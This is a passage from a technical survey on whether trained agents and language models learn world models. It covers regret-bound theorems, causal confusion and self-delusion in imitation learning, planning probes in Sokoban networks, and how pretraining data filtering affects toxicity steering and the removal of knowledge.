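δ = *w* · 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

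For the bet on at most two openings, *m* is about 0.117. An agent that falls 5% short of the best success rate on that bet can choose the wrong side at most about 13% of the time. Close bets are weak evidence of what an agent knows, because choosing the wrong side barely lowers its success rate.

Nayebi extends the argument to agents that don't observe the whole state and must rely on memory. If one history makes an event likely and another makes it unlikely, an agent with the same memory after both must bet badly after at least one of them. An agent with low regret must therefore remember such histories differently, which is closer to tracking a latent variable than learning a list of transition probabilities is. But Nayebi notes that no theorem can prove an agent must distinguish states if its goals never depend on the difference. In CoinRun with a fixed coin, for example, the agent never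 needs to tell the coin from the end of the level during training.

### How much do the theorems assume?

One objection is that the goals come close to asking for the answer. An agent that can bet correctly on how often a door opens, for every door and every number of pushes, must know how often doors open. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find this class of goals unnatural and study an agent with a single reward function instead. They assume that every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. Learning which policy is optimal then gives exactly

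*N* log₂ *m* bits

of information about the environment, where *N* is the number of states and *m* is now the number of actions. The result is the same for any reward function that isn't constant across states.

For an environment with 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits, just enough to specify the best action in each state, while describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. A perfect agent with one goal therefore has to have a policy that contains some information about its environment, but the policy can leave nearly everything else undetermined. Comparing this result with the one for many goals roughly shows how much varied goals add.

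Richens and colleagues partly answer the objection. Their proof needs only a small subset of the goals, and they expect that many other sets of tasks would work. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, requires less of the agent by using goals with only two alternative sequences. For example, the agent chooses between a door that opens three times in a row and one that fails to open five times in a row.

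Cifuentes also extends the original theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided δ is below ½. However, Cifuentes points out that the goals in the proof require little of the agent. If every state looks the same, an agent can still do as well as possible on them by choosing the likelier alternative at the start and then moving at random forever, because the goals have no deadline and random moves eventually bring it to the right state. The agent needs to know *p* and do some arithmetic, but it doesn't need to know where it is or notice when it has achieved the goal.

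The extended theorem could fail if speed mattered. It also depends on defining goals by the hidden states. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in the world of identical-looking states doesn't need to know the rules at all. So the extension shows that the agent's choices reflect how the world works, but not that the agent tracks the world's current state. In the network trained on Manhattan taxi routes, state tracking was the ability that failed on long rides.

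### Recoverable information and explicit representation

All these theorems concern information that an observer can recover from an agent's behaviour. They don't show that the agent represents anything explicitly. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the assumptions of Richens and colleagues. An observer could work out the transition probabilities by comparing the table's choices across many goals, but no single entry would contain a probability, because each choice shows only which of two alternatives the agent treated as more likely.

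Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they don't claim that the agent uses it to plan. They also point out that the information must be somewhere in the network, since its activations determine its choices. But while the network pursues one goal, it needs to compute only one comparison, so a probe applied then might find nothing that resembles *p*. A practical network with limited memory can't store a table for every goal, which gives some reason to expect a more compact code. That reason comes from the limits of networks and training, which the theorem doesn't address.

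Unlike probing, the method needs no access to the activations and no labelled states, so nobody can object that a probe learned the information itself rather than finding it in the agent. But the method can miss knowledge that a probe would find. An agent might represent the world accurately but plan too badly to satisfy the regret bound, in which case the theorem would not apply.

### Changed environments and causal models

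Adapting to changes in the environment can require knowledge that an agent wouldn't need for goals alone, however varied. Suppose the sign on the door agrees with the lock 90% of the time. The sign may be set to match the lock, or a guard may read the sign and set the lock to match it. Both arrangements produce the same records. Then someone reverses the sign. If the sign was set to match the lock, the lock hasn't changed, and the agent should believe the opposite of what it reads. If the guard follows the sign, the lock changes too, and the agent should keep trusting the sign. An agent that responds correctly in both cases must have learned whether the sign depends on the lock or the lock depends on the sign.

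Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent makes one decision and receives a payoff, called utility, that depends on the decision and the environment. An intervention changes the environment, for example by reversing a variable, fixing its value or adding noise. The agent is told what changed and has to choose well without further training.

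If the agent chooses optimally after every such intervention, its choices determine the complete causal graph of the variables that affect its utility, including any the agent never observes, together with their probabilities. The proof mixes interventions and finds the proportions at which the best decision changes, much as the other theorem's proof finds the point at which an agent switches bets. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may omit weak causal links. While the regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after any of these interventions.

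The result has exceptions only in finely tuned environments. For instance, a variable might change how much the payoff fluctuates without changing its average. The agent's best decision then never depends on that variable, so the observer can't recover it.

An agent therefore has to learn more to handle varied environments than to pursue varied goals. Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and point out that an agent needs only transition probabilities to pursue any goal in a fixed world. It generally can't tell from those probabilities which of two variables that occur together, such as the sign and the lock, causes the other, but it needs to know this only if it must cope with interventions.

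The causal theorem's assumptions are also demanding. The agent must handle a very large set of interventions, covering every variable in the environment, and its decision must not affect the variables that its utility depends on. The second assumption excludes most of reinforcement learning, where actions change the state. The survey *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later extension to tasks where actions do affect those variables.

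Neither theorem implies that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt stress that no agent can learn the direction of a causal link from training data that don't determine it, however strong the incentive. Imitators that mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause have a related problem. In CoinRun, moving the coin is an intervention on one variable. The agents that had never experienced this intervention in training played the game well but failed the test, so they fall outside the theorem, which applies to agents that have already shown they can adapt.

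### Recovering the state from varied behaviour

In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) prove a result about the representation learned by Contrastive Successor Features, an existing method in which an agent explores without external reward and learns a range of skills. The variety here comes from the agent's own behaviour.

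Each skill is a direction *z*, a vector of length 1. An encoder φ turns an observation *o* into a list of features, and the agent earns

reward = [φ(*o*′) − φ(*o*)] · *z*

where *o*′ is the next observation. It therefore learns to act so that its features move in the direction of the current skill. At the same time, the encoder learns to make the skill recognisable from each pair of successive observations. With the skill "north", for example, the agent should change its observations in a way that nobody would confuse with "east".

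Reizinger and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the encoder recovers the true state *s* up to a linear map:

φ(*o*) = *A* *s*

The matrix *A* is the same for every state, so a linear readout can recover the position, speed or joint angles of a simulated robot from φ. Researchers call a quantity identifiable when the data and the assumptions determine it in this way. Unlike the theorems of Richens and colleagues, this result makes a prediction that a linear probe can test.

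The most important condition is that the policies are diverse. An ideal observer who sees two successive states must be able to tell which skill produced the change, and the skills must span every dimension of the state. If no skill ever changes the robot's height, the encoder need not represent height. The state must also tend to change in direction *z* under skill *z*, with probability proportional to exp(*κ* *z* · (*s*′ − *s*)), where *κ* sets how concentrated the changes are. Across all skills, every direction of change must be equally common. Finally, different states must look different, and the encoder must reach the optimum of its training objective.

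Uniformly random actions fail the first condition. If the agent acts at random whatever its skill, its behaviour contains no information about the skill, so the encoder has nothing to learn from. Random walks worked well for the taxi models because those models had to predict the next move, whereas the skill learner's training signal comes from distinguishing its own policies. How much a kind of variety helps therefore depends on the training objective as well as the data.

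Experiments on simulated robots tested the prediction. When the encoder received the robot's state directly, a linear map from the features to the true state fitted well, both for single states and for changes between states. This result is informative because the encoder could have discarded part of its input and still scored well, but learning from images is a harder test. When the encoder received only images of a four-legged robot, the features still matched the state well, but the match for changes between states was more moderate.

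As the theory predicts, training a simulated robot called Ant with a small fixed set of skills narrowed the range of states it visited and made the linear fit less accurate. Drawing new skills throughout training avoided the problem. This experiment doesn't separate the effect of skill diversity from that of state coverage, because an agent with fewer skills also visits fewer states.

In another experiment with the same robot, Reizinger and colleagues gave the encoder fewer dimensions than the true state has. The linear fit got worse, but the agent still did well on new tasks. It could reach those goals without a linear encoding of the full state, as one would expect if only some of the state was relevant to them.

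The evidence for the statistical assumptions is indirect. The assumptions concern how the true state changes, but the supporting measurements come from the learned features, which match the true state only if the theorem already applies. Real robots are also unlikely to change state by equal amounts in every direction. The good linear fits suggest that the method tolerates some departure from the assumptions, but according to the paper, other environments need testing.

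## Recorded behaviour against the learner's own trials

A learner that chooses its own actions can break correlations that the recorded actor created. The expert who heard about the lock by phone never tried a locked door, but a learner without a phone will soon try one. But the learner's own trials don't break correlations that the environment creates. The CoinRun agents chose all their own actions, and goal misgeneralisation still occurred because every training level had its coin at the end.

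A learner's own data also change as it improves. A chess program that plays against itself trains mostly on blunders at first and on well-played positions later. A learner can stop collecting useful data too soon. If it fails twice at the door and then uses only the window, it gets no more evidence about the lock.

### Braking because the brake light is on

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive by copying the same person. One is given a view of the road and the dashboard, and the other a view of only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but the first drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on. The light is off when it sets out, so nothing makes it start braking. This is causal confusion, in which a model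 treats something that merely accompanies the expert's actions as their cause.

A model can achieve a low prediction loss by relying on the brake light, so the loss gives only a weak training signal for recognising pedestrians. Suppose pedestrians fully determine when the driver brakes, the driver brakes in half of all video frames, and braking starts or stops in one frame out of 20. The light shows what the driver was doing a moment ago, which reduces the loss from 1 bit per action to 0.286 bits. Recognising pedestrians as well would remove only those remaining 0.286 bits. Predictions based on the light are wrong only in the frames where braking should start or stop, but those frames matter most for safety.

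De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the video game Pong, the action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. The network that saw this number predicted unseen expert actions better than the one that didn't, but it scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment in a realistic video game, where a network that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, with wide variation).

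The researchers trained one network to imitate the expert from any subset of the input variables, let it act using different subsets, and favoured the subsets that earned more reward. In two simple control tasks, this corrected the mistake by finding the true causes within tens of episodes. The method needs inputs that come as separate variables, such as position and speed, and it did worse when the researchers mixed these variables together.

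Causal confusion arises only when a misleading cue is easier to use than the true cause. It does harm only when the learner's actions lead to situations where the cue and the cause no longer match. It remains a problem in robotics. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), some robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and each such case has needed its own fix. The only general remedy is to ask an expert for corrections while the learner acts, which is expensive. Some researchers attribute the failures to unfamiliar states that the learner reaches through its own errors, rather than to causal confusion. Under either explanation, data from the learner's own runs should help.

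### Mistaking a choice for evidence

A problem that is harder to fix arises when the record leaves out something the expert knew, such as the phone call about the lock. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Only the expert knows which box has the prize. A model trained on the expert's records has to pick a box at random, but then predicts with certainty that the box it picked contains the prize.

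Let θ be the box with the prize and *a* the chosen box. After watching the expert choose, an observer should update by Bayes' rule:

*P*(θ | *a*) ∝ *P*(θ) · *P*(*a* | θ)

The model's own choice didn't depend on θ, so it should change nothing:

*P*(θ | do(*a*)) = *P*(θ)

Here do(*a*) means that the model set *a* itself. Applying the first rule where the second holds is an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

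One demonstration uses five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Seeing the expert play machine 3 therefore multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than any particular other one, by six. A deluded model applies the same factor when it chooses machine 3 itself. If the machine then doesn't pay, the odds fall by a factor of three, which leaves them twice as high as before the choice, so the model becomes more confident in the machine even after losing.

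The model settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of them, it chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 plays, although it won only five times. When the researchers stopped it from treating its own choices as evidence, it came to favour the best machine in all three runs. The model had the exact probabilities for the expert's play from the start, so more recordings of the expert couldn't have improved it.

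*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* treats causal confusion and self-delusion as special cases of hidden confounding, with the road hazard as the hidden variable in the braking example. This is mathematically convenient but obscures whether the model's input contains the information it needs. The driving network could have learned the right rule because the pedestrian was visible in its input, whereas the model in the self-delusion example has no input that indicates where the prize is.

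Self-delusion disappears if the observations reveal what the expert knew, and it does little harm if they soon give strong evidence of it. Otherwise, one remedy is for an expert who knows θ to watch the learner act and say at each step what they would have done. The loss compares the learner's prediction with the expert's answer, but the learner's own action goes into the history. A fixed set of recordings can't replace this expert, because once the learner departs from a recorded action, the recording no longer shows what would have followed. Another recording that begins with the learner's action may come from a case with a different θ.

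The learner's own rewarded trials also remove the false evidence, because its choices in them depend only on what it has seen. Language-model agents that learn from their own attempts get this kind of data.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

An imitator can still learn to experiment if the recordings show someone experimenting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) used systems of five variables, A to E, with random causal links between them. In each recording, an expert first sets every variable in turn and observes what changes. The expert then uses the results to choose an action that will maximise a given variable.

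The researchers trained an agent by behaviour cloning on these recordings, but left out every system in which D affects E, even indirectly. They then tested it on systems where E depended most strongly on D or on a chain of causes through D. The agent carried out the experiments, used the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to test only the five that a cue marked as relevant, including in combinations absent from the recordings.

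This is consistent with the argument about the boxes. The expert begins the experiments without knowing the causal links, so its early actions contain no hidden information about them. The agent also sees all the results that the expert's later choices depend on. If the expert had known the links in advance and skipped the experiments, copying its actions would have given the agent no way to discover them.

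Written explanations helped in a harder task, where the agent saw images of objects and had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. It learned better when it also had to predict explanations of its experiments, such as a statement that shape was the relevant feature. In another version, the rewarded object always differed from the others in all three features, so the agent couldn't tell from the rewards which one mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about colour or texture followed those features, because the explanations added the latent variable to the training data.

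Lampinen and colleagues also gave Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, four worked examples of such experiments. It could then handle a feature that had never been relevant in the examples, but only if the prompt included explanations or reasoning. The causal systems in the study were small and had no feedback loops, and the cloned agents had unlimited fresh recordings. Lampinen and colleagues expect agents trained through their own actions to be more robust in general.

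### Watching another learner

Learning from recordings can fail even when the recorded agent has no hidden expert knowledge. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares a network that learns by playing Atari games with an identical one that trains on the same stream of data without choosing any actions. The passive network generally fails to learn adequately from data that are enough for the active one.

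The two networks tend to assign similar values to the actions that the active one takes, but their values for other actions differ more. On average, their highest-valued actions differ in more than 75% of the states that the active network visits. In about 12 of 57 games, the passive network increasingly overestimates some action values, probably because only an active learner tries the actions it overvalues and so gets its estimates corrected. These results concern performance and value estimates, so they don't show whether the passive network represents less of the game.

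### What different training signals leave in a network

*Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) directly compares the representations of eight networks with the same visual architecture, all trained on images from a simulated rat's point of view. One learned from reward as it controlled the rat in four tasks, such as jumping over gaps. The other seven trained on images from its exploration. Four of them learned to predict labels, such as the current task or the rat's orientation, and three learned without labels, for example by reconstructing the image.

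The reward-trained network differed most from the others. Capturing 85% of the variation in its last visual layer took 22 dimensions, compared with 1 to 7 for the networks trained on labels and 5 to 11 for those trained without them. Each of its units also responded to fewer images. But untrained networks had high-dimensional activity too, so reward may have preserved this property rather than created it. The researchers had only one reward-trained network but three copies of each of the others.

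They then tried to clone the agent's actions. A network that saw only images did badly. It did much better when they added information about the body's position, but it reduced the activity of its visual part to zero, even though the tasks require vision. The agent seems to use vision to identify goals and plan over longer periods, whereas the body's position is more useful for predicting the next movement. The original agent had memory and the cloned network didn't, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reward. It does show that copying an agent's next action can lead a network to discard information that the agent needed for its goals.

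AlphaZero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level, never trained on human games. Its network learns to predict the result of each game and the moves chosen by a search that runs 800 simulations per move. The loss is therefore much like the one used in imitation learning, but the network imitates a slightly stronger version of itself, and the games improve as it does. AlphaZero also adds randomness to its choice of moves to keep the games varied.

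In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes for more than a hundred human chess concepts, such as king safety and having both bishops. The probes predicted many of these concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from its input. Early in training, the network's estimate of who would win depended mainly on each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later, and a second training run developed in much the same way.

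A network can therefore learn chess concepts that matter for winning without any human games to imitate. The probes show only correlation, though. The network also receives the board as input, so it never has to infer the position from a list of moves. Probing for human concepts can't reveal concepts that people lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) finds features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games. The researchers extracted new concepts from the network and had four leading grandmasters study examples of them.

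Sokoban provides stronger evidence that a network uses what it represents. In this puzzle, an agent pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network trained only by reward. For each square, linear probes on the network's activations could predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, in which direction, and from which side the agent would next step onto it. Probes on the raw board did far worse. These variables describe the agent's future behaviour, which isn't in the input.

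The researchers tested whether the agent followed these plans by editing them in levels with a short and a long route. They added the probes' directions to the activations so that the network represented the long route as its plan. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Edits using random probes succeeded at most 34% of the time. During training, the probes could first read the plans at about the time when the agent began to benefit from extra computation before its first move.

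*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar network contains a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the mechanism. The network's weights encode how each action changes a position, and the network uses them to extend plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It has therefore learned some of Sokoban's rules, although its training objective did not include predicting the next state.

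None of this shows that reward was necessary. Nobody in these studies trained a model to imitate an expert on the same levels and then looked for the same plans in it, and the models that Kobayashi and colleagues trained by imitation also represented the current subgoal.

### Choosing what goes into a fixed dataset

When a learner can't act for itself, whoever assembles its data can still choose whose actions to include. Smith and Wellman (2023), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, varied this choice in Harvest, a game in which two players pick apples that grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. They trained seven networks to predict the next observation and reward, each on data from a different combination of one random policy and two strong ones. The strong policies came from a procedure that repeatedly trains new players to do well against the existing ones. Each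 network got a million steps of data, and the tests included a strong policy that none of them had seen.

The network trained only on the strong policies predicted observations best, but its recall for rewards was only 0.26 ± 0.07. Adding the random policy to the training data raised this to 0.37 ± 0.11. These ranges overlap, so the improvement is only suggestive. Strong players pick so many apples that few remain, so their games contain few rewards. A random partner leaves more apples for the other player. Accuracy would have been a misleading measure, because the network trained only on random play was 73% accurate, against 50% for the one trained on strong play, by always predicting no reward.

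Smith and Wellman measured predictions, not internal representations. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, provide some evidence about both representation and performance. They start from a 1930 experiment in which rats that had wandered through a maze without food later found it almost as directly as rats rewarded from the beginning. Their model learns from pairs of observations in a random walk, and estimates

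*G*(*x*, *y*, τ) = log [*P*(*y* is reached τ steps after *x*) / *P*(*y*)]

This score is high if a walker starting at *x* is more likely than usual to be at *y* after τ steps. A separate model predicts the immediate result of each action, and the planner picks the action that most increases the chance of reaching the goal.

A model can therefore learn what it needs to reach a goal from walks that weren't aimed at any goal. Kong and colleagues prove that, in an idealised random walk, *G* reveals the shortest walkable distance between two points when τ is small, and which regions are connected when τ is larger. If a narrow doorway joins two rooms, a walker's position soon gives little information about which corner it started in, but still indicates which room. Probing the trained model's representations showed the same shift from local distances to connections between regions. Here the researchers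 built in the use of the representation, since the planner reads the scores directly.

The better version of the planner reached 92% of goals in the smaller of two mazes and 79% in the larger one, while the best competing method reached 49% and 2%. The comparison is uneven because the main models had four million steps on a regular grid, while the competitors had one million steps of continuous random movement. Experiments that keep the method and vary the data are more informative. In the smaller maze, 100,000 steps across the whole maze gave a success rate of 45%, but four million steps confined to half of it gave only 24%. Coverage alone wasn't enough in the larger maze, where success rose from 1% to 76% as the walk grew from 100,000 to four million steps, even though the shortest walk had already passed through each cell about 73 times.

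Kong and colleagues also mixed expert and noisy data in a task where a robot moves a cube. The table compares their planner with LeWM, which plans by simulating several steps ahead.

| Share of expert data | Success of the new planner | Success of LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.8% | 63.3% |
| 25% | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 92.6% | 62.3% |
| 75% | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 87.6% | 71.0% |

The data in the 0% row come from an expert plan with added noise and one action in ten replaced by a random one, not from random play. Small departures from expert behaviour helped the new planner, perhaps because they showed more of the connections between states. LeWM did best on expert data alone, so the right mixture depends on the learner. These success rates don't measure whether the mixture changed what either model represents.

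Offline reinforcement learning can also use recorded actions to decide which features of a state to keep. In *Behavior Prior Representation Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zang, Li and colleagues (2022) first train an encoder to predict the recorded action from the state. They then freeze the encoder and use rewards to train a new policy on its output. This method improved existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including ones that use images.

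Training can lead the encoder to keep only the variables needed to imitate the recorded actor. Trained on the person who always takes the window, it could discard the state of the lock, and a policy built on it could not learn to use the door only when it is open. Zang and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the new policy does at least as well as the recorded actor, because its features are sufficient for copying the actor. How much better it can do depends on whether those features also matter for the goal. When the recorded actor chose every action with equal probability, the actions contained no information about the state, and the new policy failed to improve on the actor.

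## Selection and repetition in language-model pretraining

Language models train on human writing, a much larger record of behaviour. A document is a trajectory in the sense used so far, because someone chose its words one after another, for reasons mostly not stated in the text. The behaviour policy is the mixture of everyone who wrote the collection, and developers change that mixture when they filter the documents.

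Pretraining filters discard most web text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied common filters to a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An English-language filter kept 28.2% of the tokens, the simple rules behind the RefinedWeb dataset kept 13%, and the full procedure for the DCLM-Baseline dataset kept 2.1%. Developers also filter for content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing near-duplicates, sexual material and sensitive personal data.

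A filter reweights the distribution of documents:

*P*(text | kept) = *P*(text) · *P*(kept | text) / *P*(kept)

Suppose 5% of documents are toxic, and a filter removes 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Toxic documents make up about 0.55% of what remains. The entropy of the toxicity variable, which limits how much knowing it can help predict any one word, falls from 0.286 bits to 0.049 bits. The toxic share differs by a similar factor between real datasets. According to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2 were toxic, compared with 0.6% of those in C4, a web dataset filtered with a list of offensive words. The filter also removes harmless uses of those words.

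The analogy with games fails in three ways. The rules of Othello determine the board and the legal moves, but any word can come next in text, and no program can compute what a writer believed. Writers also have no common goal, so the quality of text can't be measured as it is in games, by how much value a move gives up. In practice, "quality" often means a high score from a classifier. A chess model can work out the position from the earlier moves, but a language model can't infer "Canberra" from the words "the capital of Australia is". It has to store that fact during training, so repetition matters more in text than in games.

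### Adding toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether adding toxic text to the pretraining data, instead of filtering it out, could help produce a polite model. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. The 4chan posts made up from 0% to 25% of the mixture, and they trained two models at each proportion.

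The models generally wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan data rose, but they also became better at recognising it. The researchers fitted a linear probe to each attention head, using 8,960 statements that people had labelled toxic or harmless. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), but the number of especially accurate heads, which are the ones used for steering, also grew.

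The researchers steered a model by shifting the activations of 30 heads away from the toxic direction as the model wrote. In the table, an automatic rater scores toxicity from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how well the model still predicts ordinary web text.

| Steering | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
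| Weak | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |

The same steering strength does more damage to the general predictions of the model trained on the mixture, so comparing models within a row overstates its advantage. But it is still less toxic when the losses are similar, with a toxicity of 8.19 at a loss of 2.85, compared with 19.82 at 2.88 for the other model.

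The benefit stopped growing at about 10% 4chan data. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model to prefer some answers to others, worked best at 15%, where toxicity was 26.88 compared with 38.86 for the clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples gained less than two points from any mixture. Li and colleagues also tried to provoke harmful answers with 200 adversarial prompts. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the mixed one, a gap that chance could explain.

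All the toxic data came from 4chan, so the models may partly have learned to recognise that forum. The probes compared only the 0% and 25% models, so they can't explain why the benefit peaked in between.

### Rare features share directions

Li and colleagues explain the result with a toy model. Its data come from three simple processes that each repeat four symbols in a different order, giving 12 features to represent. The transformer's activations have only four dimensions, so the features must overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of feature *i* as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

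*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

Here *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are directions of length 1, and the maximum is over all other features *j*. If the overlap is 0.8, shifting the activations by one unit along one direction also moves them by 0.8 along the other. In any arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions, at least one pair has an overlap of 0.43 or more.

When one process supplied little data, its features were more entangled than those of the other processes. As its share grew, the entanglement fell towards the general level of about 0.8. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may store toxicity along a direction it also uses for common concepts, so steering against toxicity would damage those concepts too. The toy model makes this plausible, but the researchers didn't measure such overlaps in OLMo.

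Later training can also separate harmful behaviour from a model's other abilities. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) followed OLMo-3-7B through its training. From the preference-training stage onwards, but not before, researchers could impair harmful responses beyond what the model's refusals accounted for, while sparing its other abilities.

### What filtering removes

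The case for filtering is much stronger when the aim is to remove knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The filtered models scored at chance on fill-in questions about the subject and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They could still use the information when a prompt supplied it, so filtering had removed the stored facts but not the ability to reason about them.

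In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective with scale. Removing whole documents left their largest model only as good at predicting medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/30 of the compute. Removing individual medical words and phrases instead reduced that fraction to about 1/7,000.

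This filtering didn't make the models harder to control. After refusal training on health questions, the model trained with medical words removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, and refused ordinary requests no more often. To explain the contrast with toxicity, Rathi and Radford argue that a filtered model can recognise medical questions by the words it never learned to use, but needs examples to recognise toxic sentences, because most of their words also appear in harmless ones. Probes support this explanation. They separated medical from non-medical words almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but in the filtered models they were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease.

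O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar division. They suspect that exposure to bad examples helps with propensities such as being abusive, which need no precise knowledge, and that filtering works for facts found in only a few documents. Both sets of results fit this account, though nobody has tested it by filtering one model's training data for both a propensity and a body of knowledge.

It is less certain whether the effects of filtering last through further training. *DETER* (2026) reports that a filtered model matched an unfiltered model's loss on medical text after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles. Predicting medical text may be easier to relearn than answering questions about pathogens, which could explain much of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*.

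Quality filtering is instead meant to make a model better in general. Mohri and colleagues trained models with repeated passes over a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl or one of five filtered versions of it. Most of the filters helped the smallest model. For models with at least 330 million parameters, training long enough on the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss, even on text chosen for its educational value. Adding documents whose words were in random order also eventually helped the larger models.

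The paper's explanation is that larger models are better at telling kinds of text apart. A model that can infer a document's source can learn from bad writing without expecting it everywhere. But the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens to repeat, so the experiment is mainly relevant to developers who are short of data. By the paper's estimate, training on all of Common Crawl might beat filtering once training compute reaches about 10³⁰ operations.

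### How often a fact must appear

Toxicity is hard to count, but facts are easier. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. They asked whether a single linear map could take a model from the subject to the answer:

*o* ≈ *W* *s* + *b*

Here *s* is the activation vector for the subject in a middle layer, and *o* is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. *W* and *b* are the same for every pair in the relation. To test the map, the researchers used it to edit the subject's activations. For example, an edit should make the model complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet". They called a relation nearly perfectly linear if such edits worked more than 90% of the time.

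They then counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence.

| Model | Average co-occurrences above which relations were nearly always linear |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

It made no difference whether a relation passed the threshold early or late in training. Co-occurrence of the subject and answer predicted linearity better (correlation 0.82) than the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59). This suggests that how often the two appear together matters more than how often either appears.

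A model can know a fact without storing it this way. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Frequency does not guarantee knowledge either. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that, over one interval of training, models forgot 5.2% of facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that had appeared at most ten times. The evidence for the thresholds is correlational, so common relations may be easier to represent for reasons other than their frequency.

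Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of the linear maps to estimate how often words had appeared in training. For answers in relations that the estimator hadn't seen, about 70% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. When an estimator fitted to OLMo was applied to GPT-J, 65% of estimates were in that range, compared with 42% when it used only the model's confidence and accuracy. When an estimator fitted to GPT-J was applied to OLMo, 49% were in that range, compared with 41% for always guessing the average. Estimates of co-occurrence were barely better than guessing the average. Single estimates can be far off. For example, "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

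### Restating a fact

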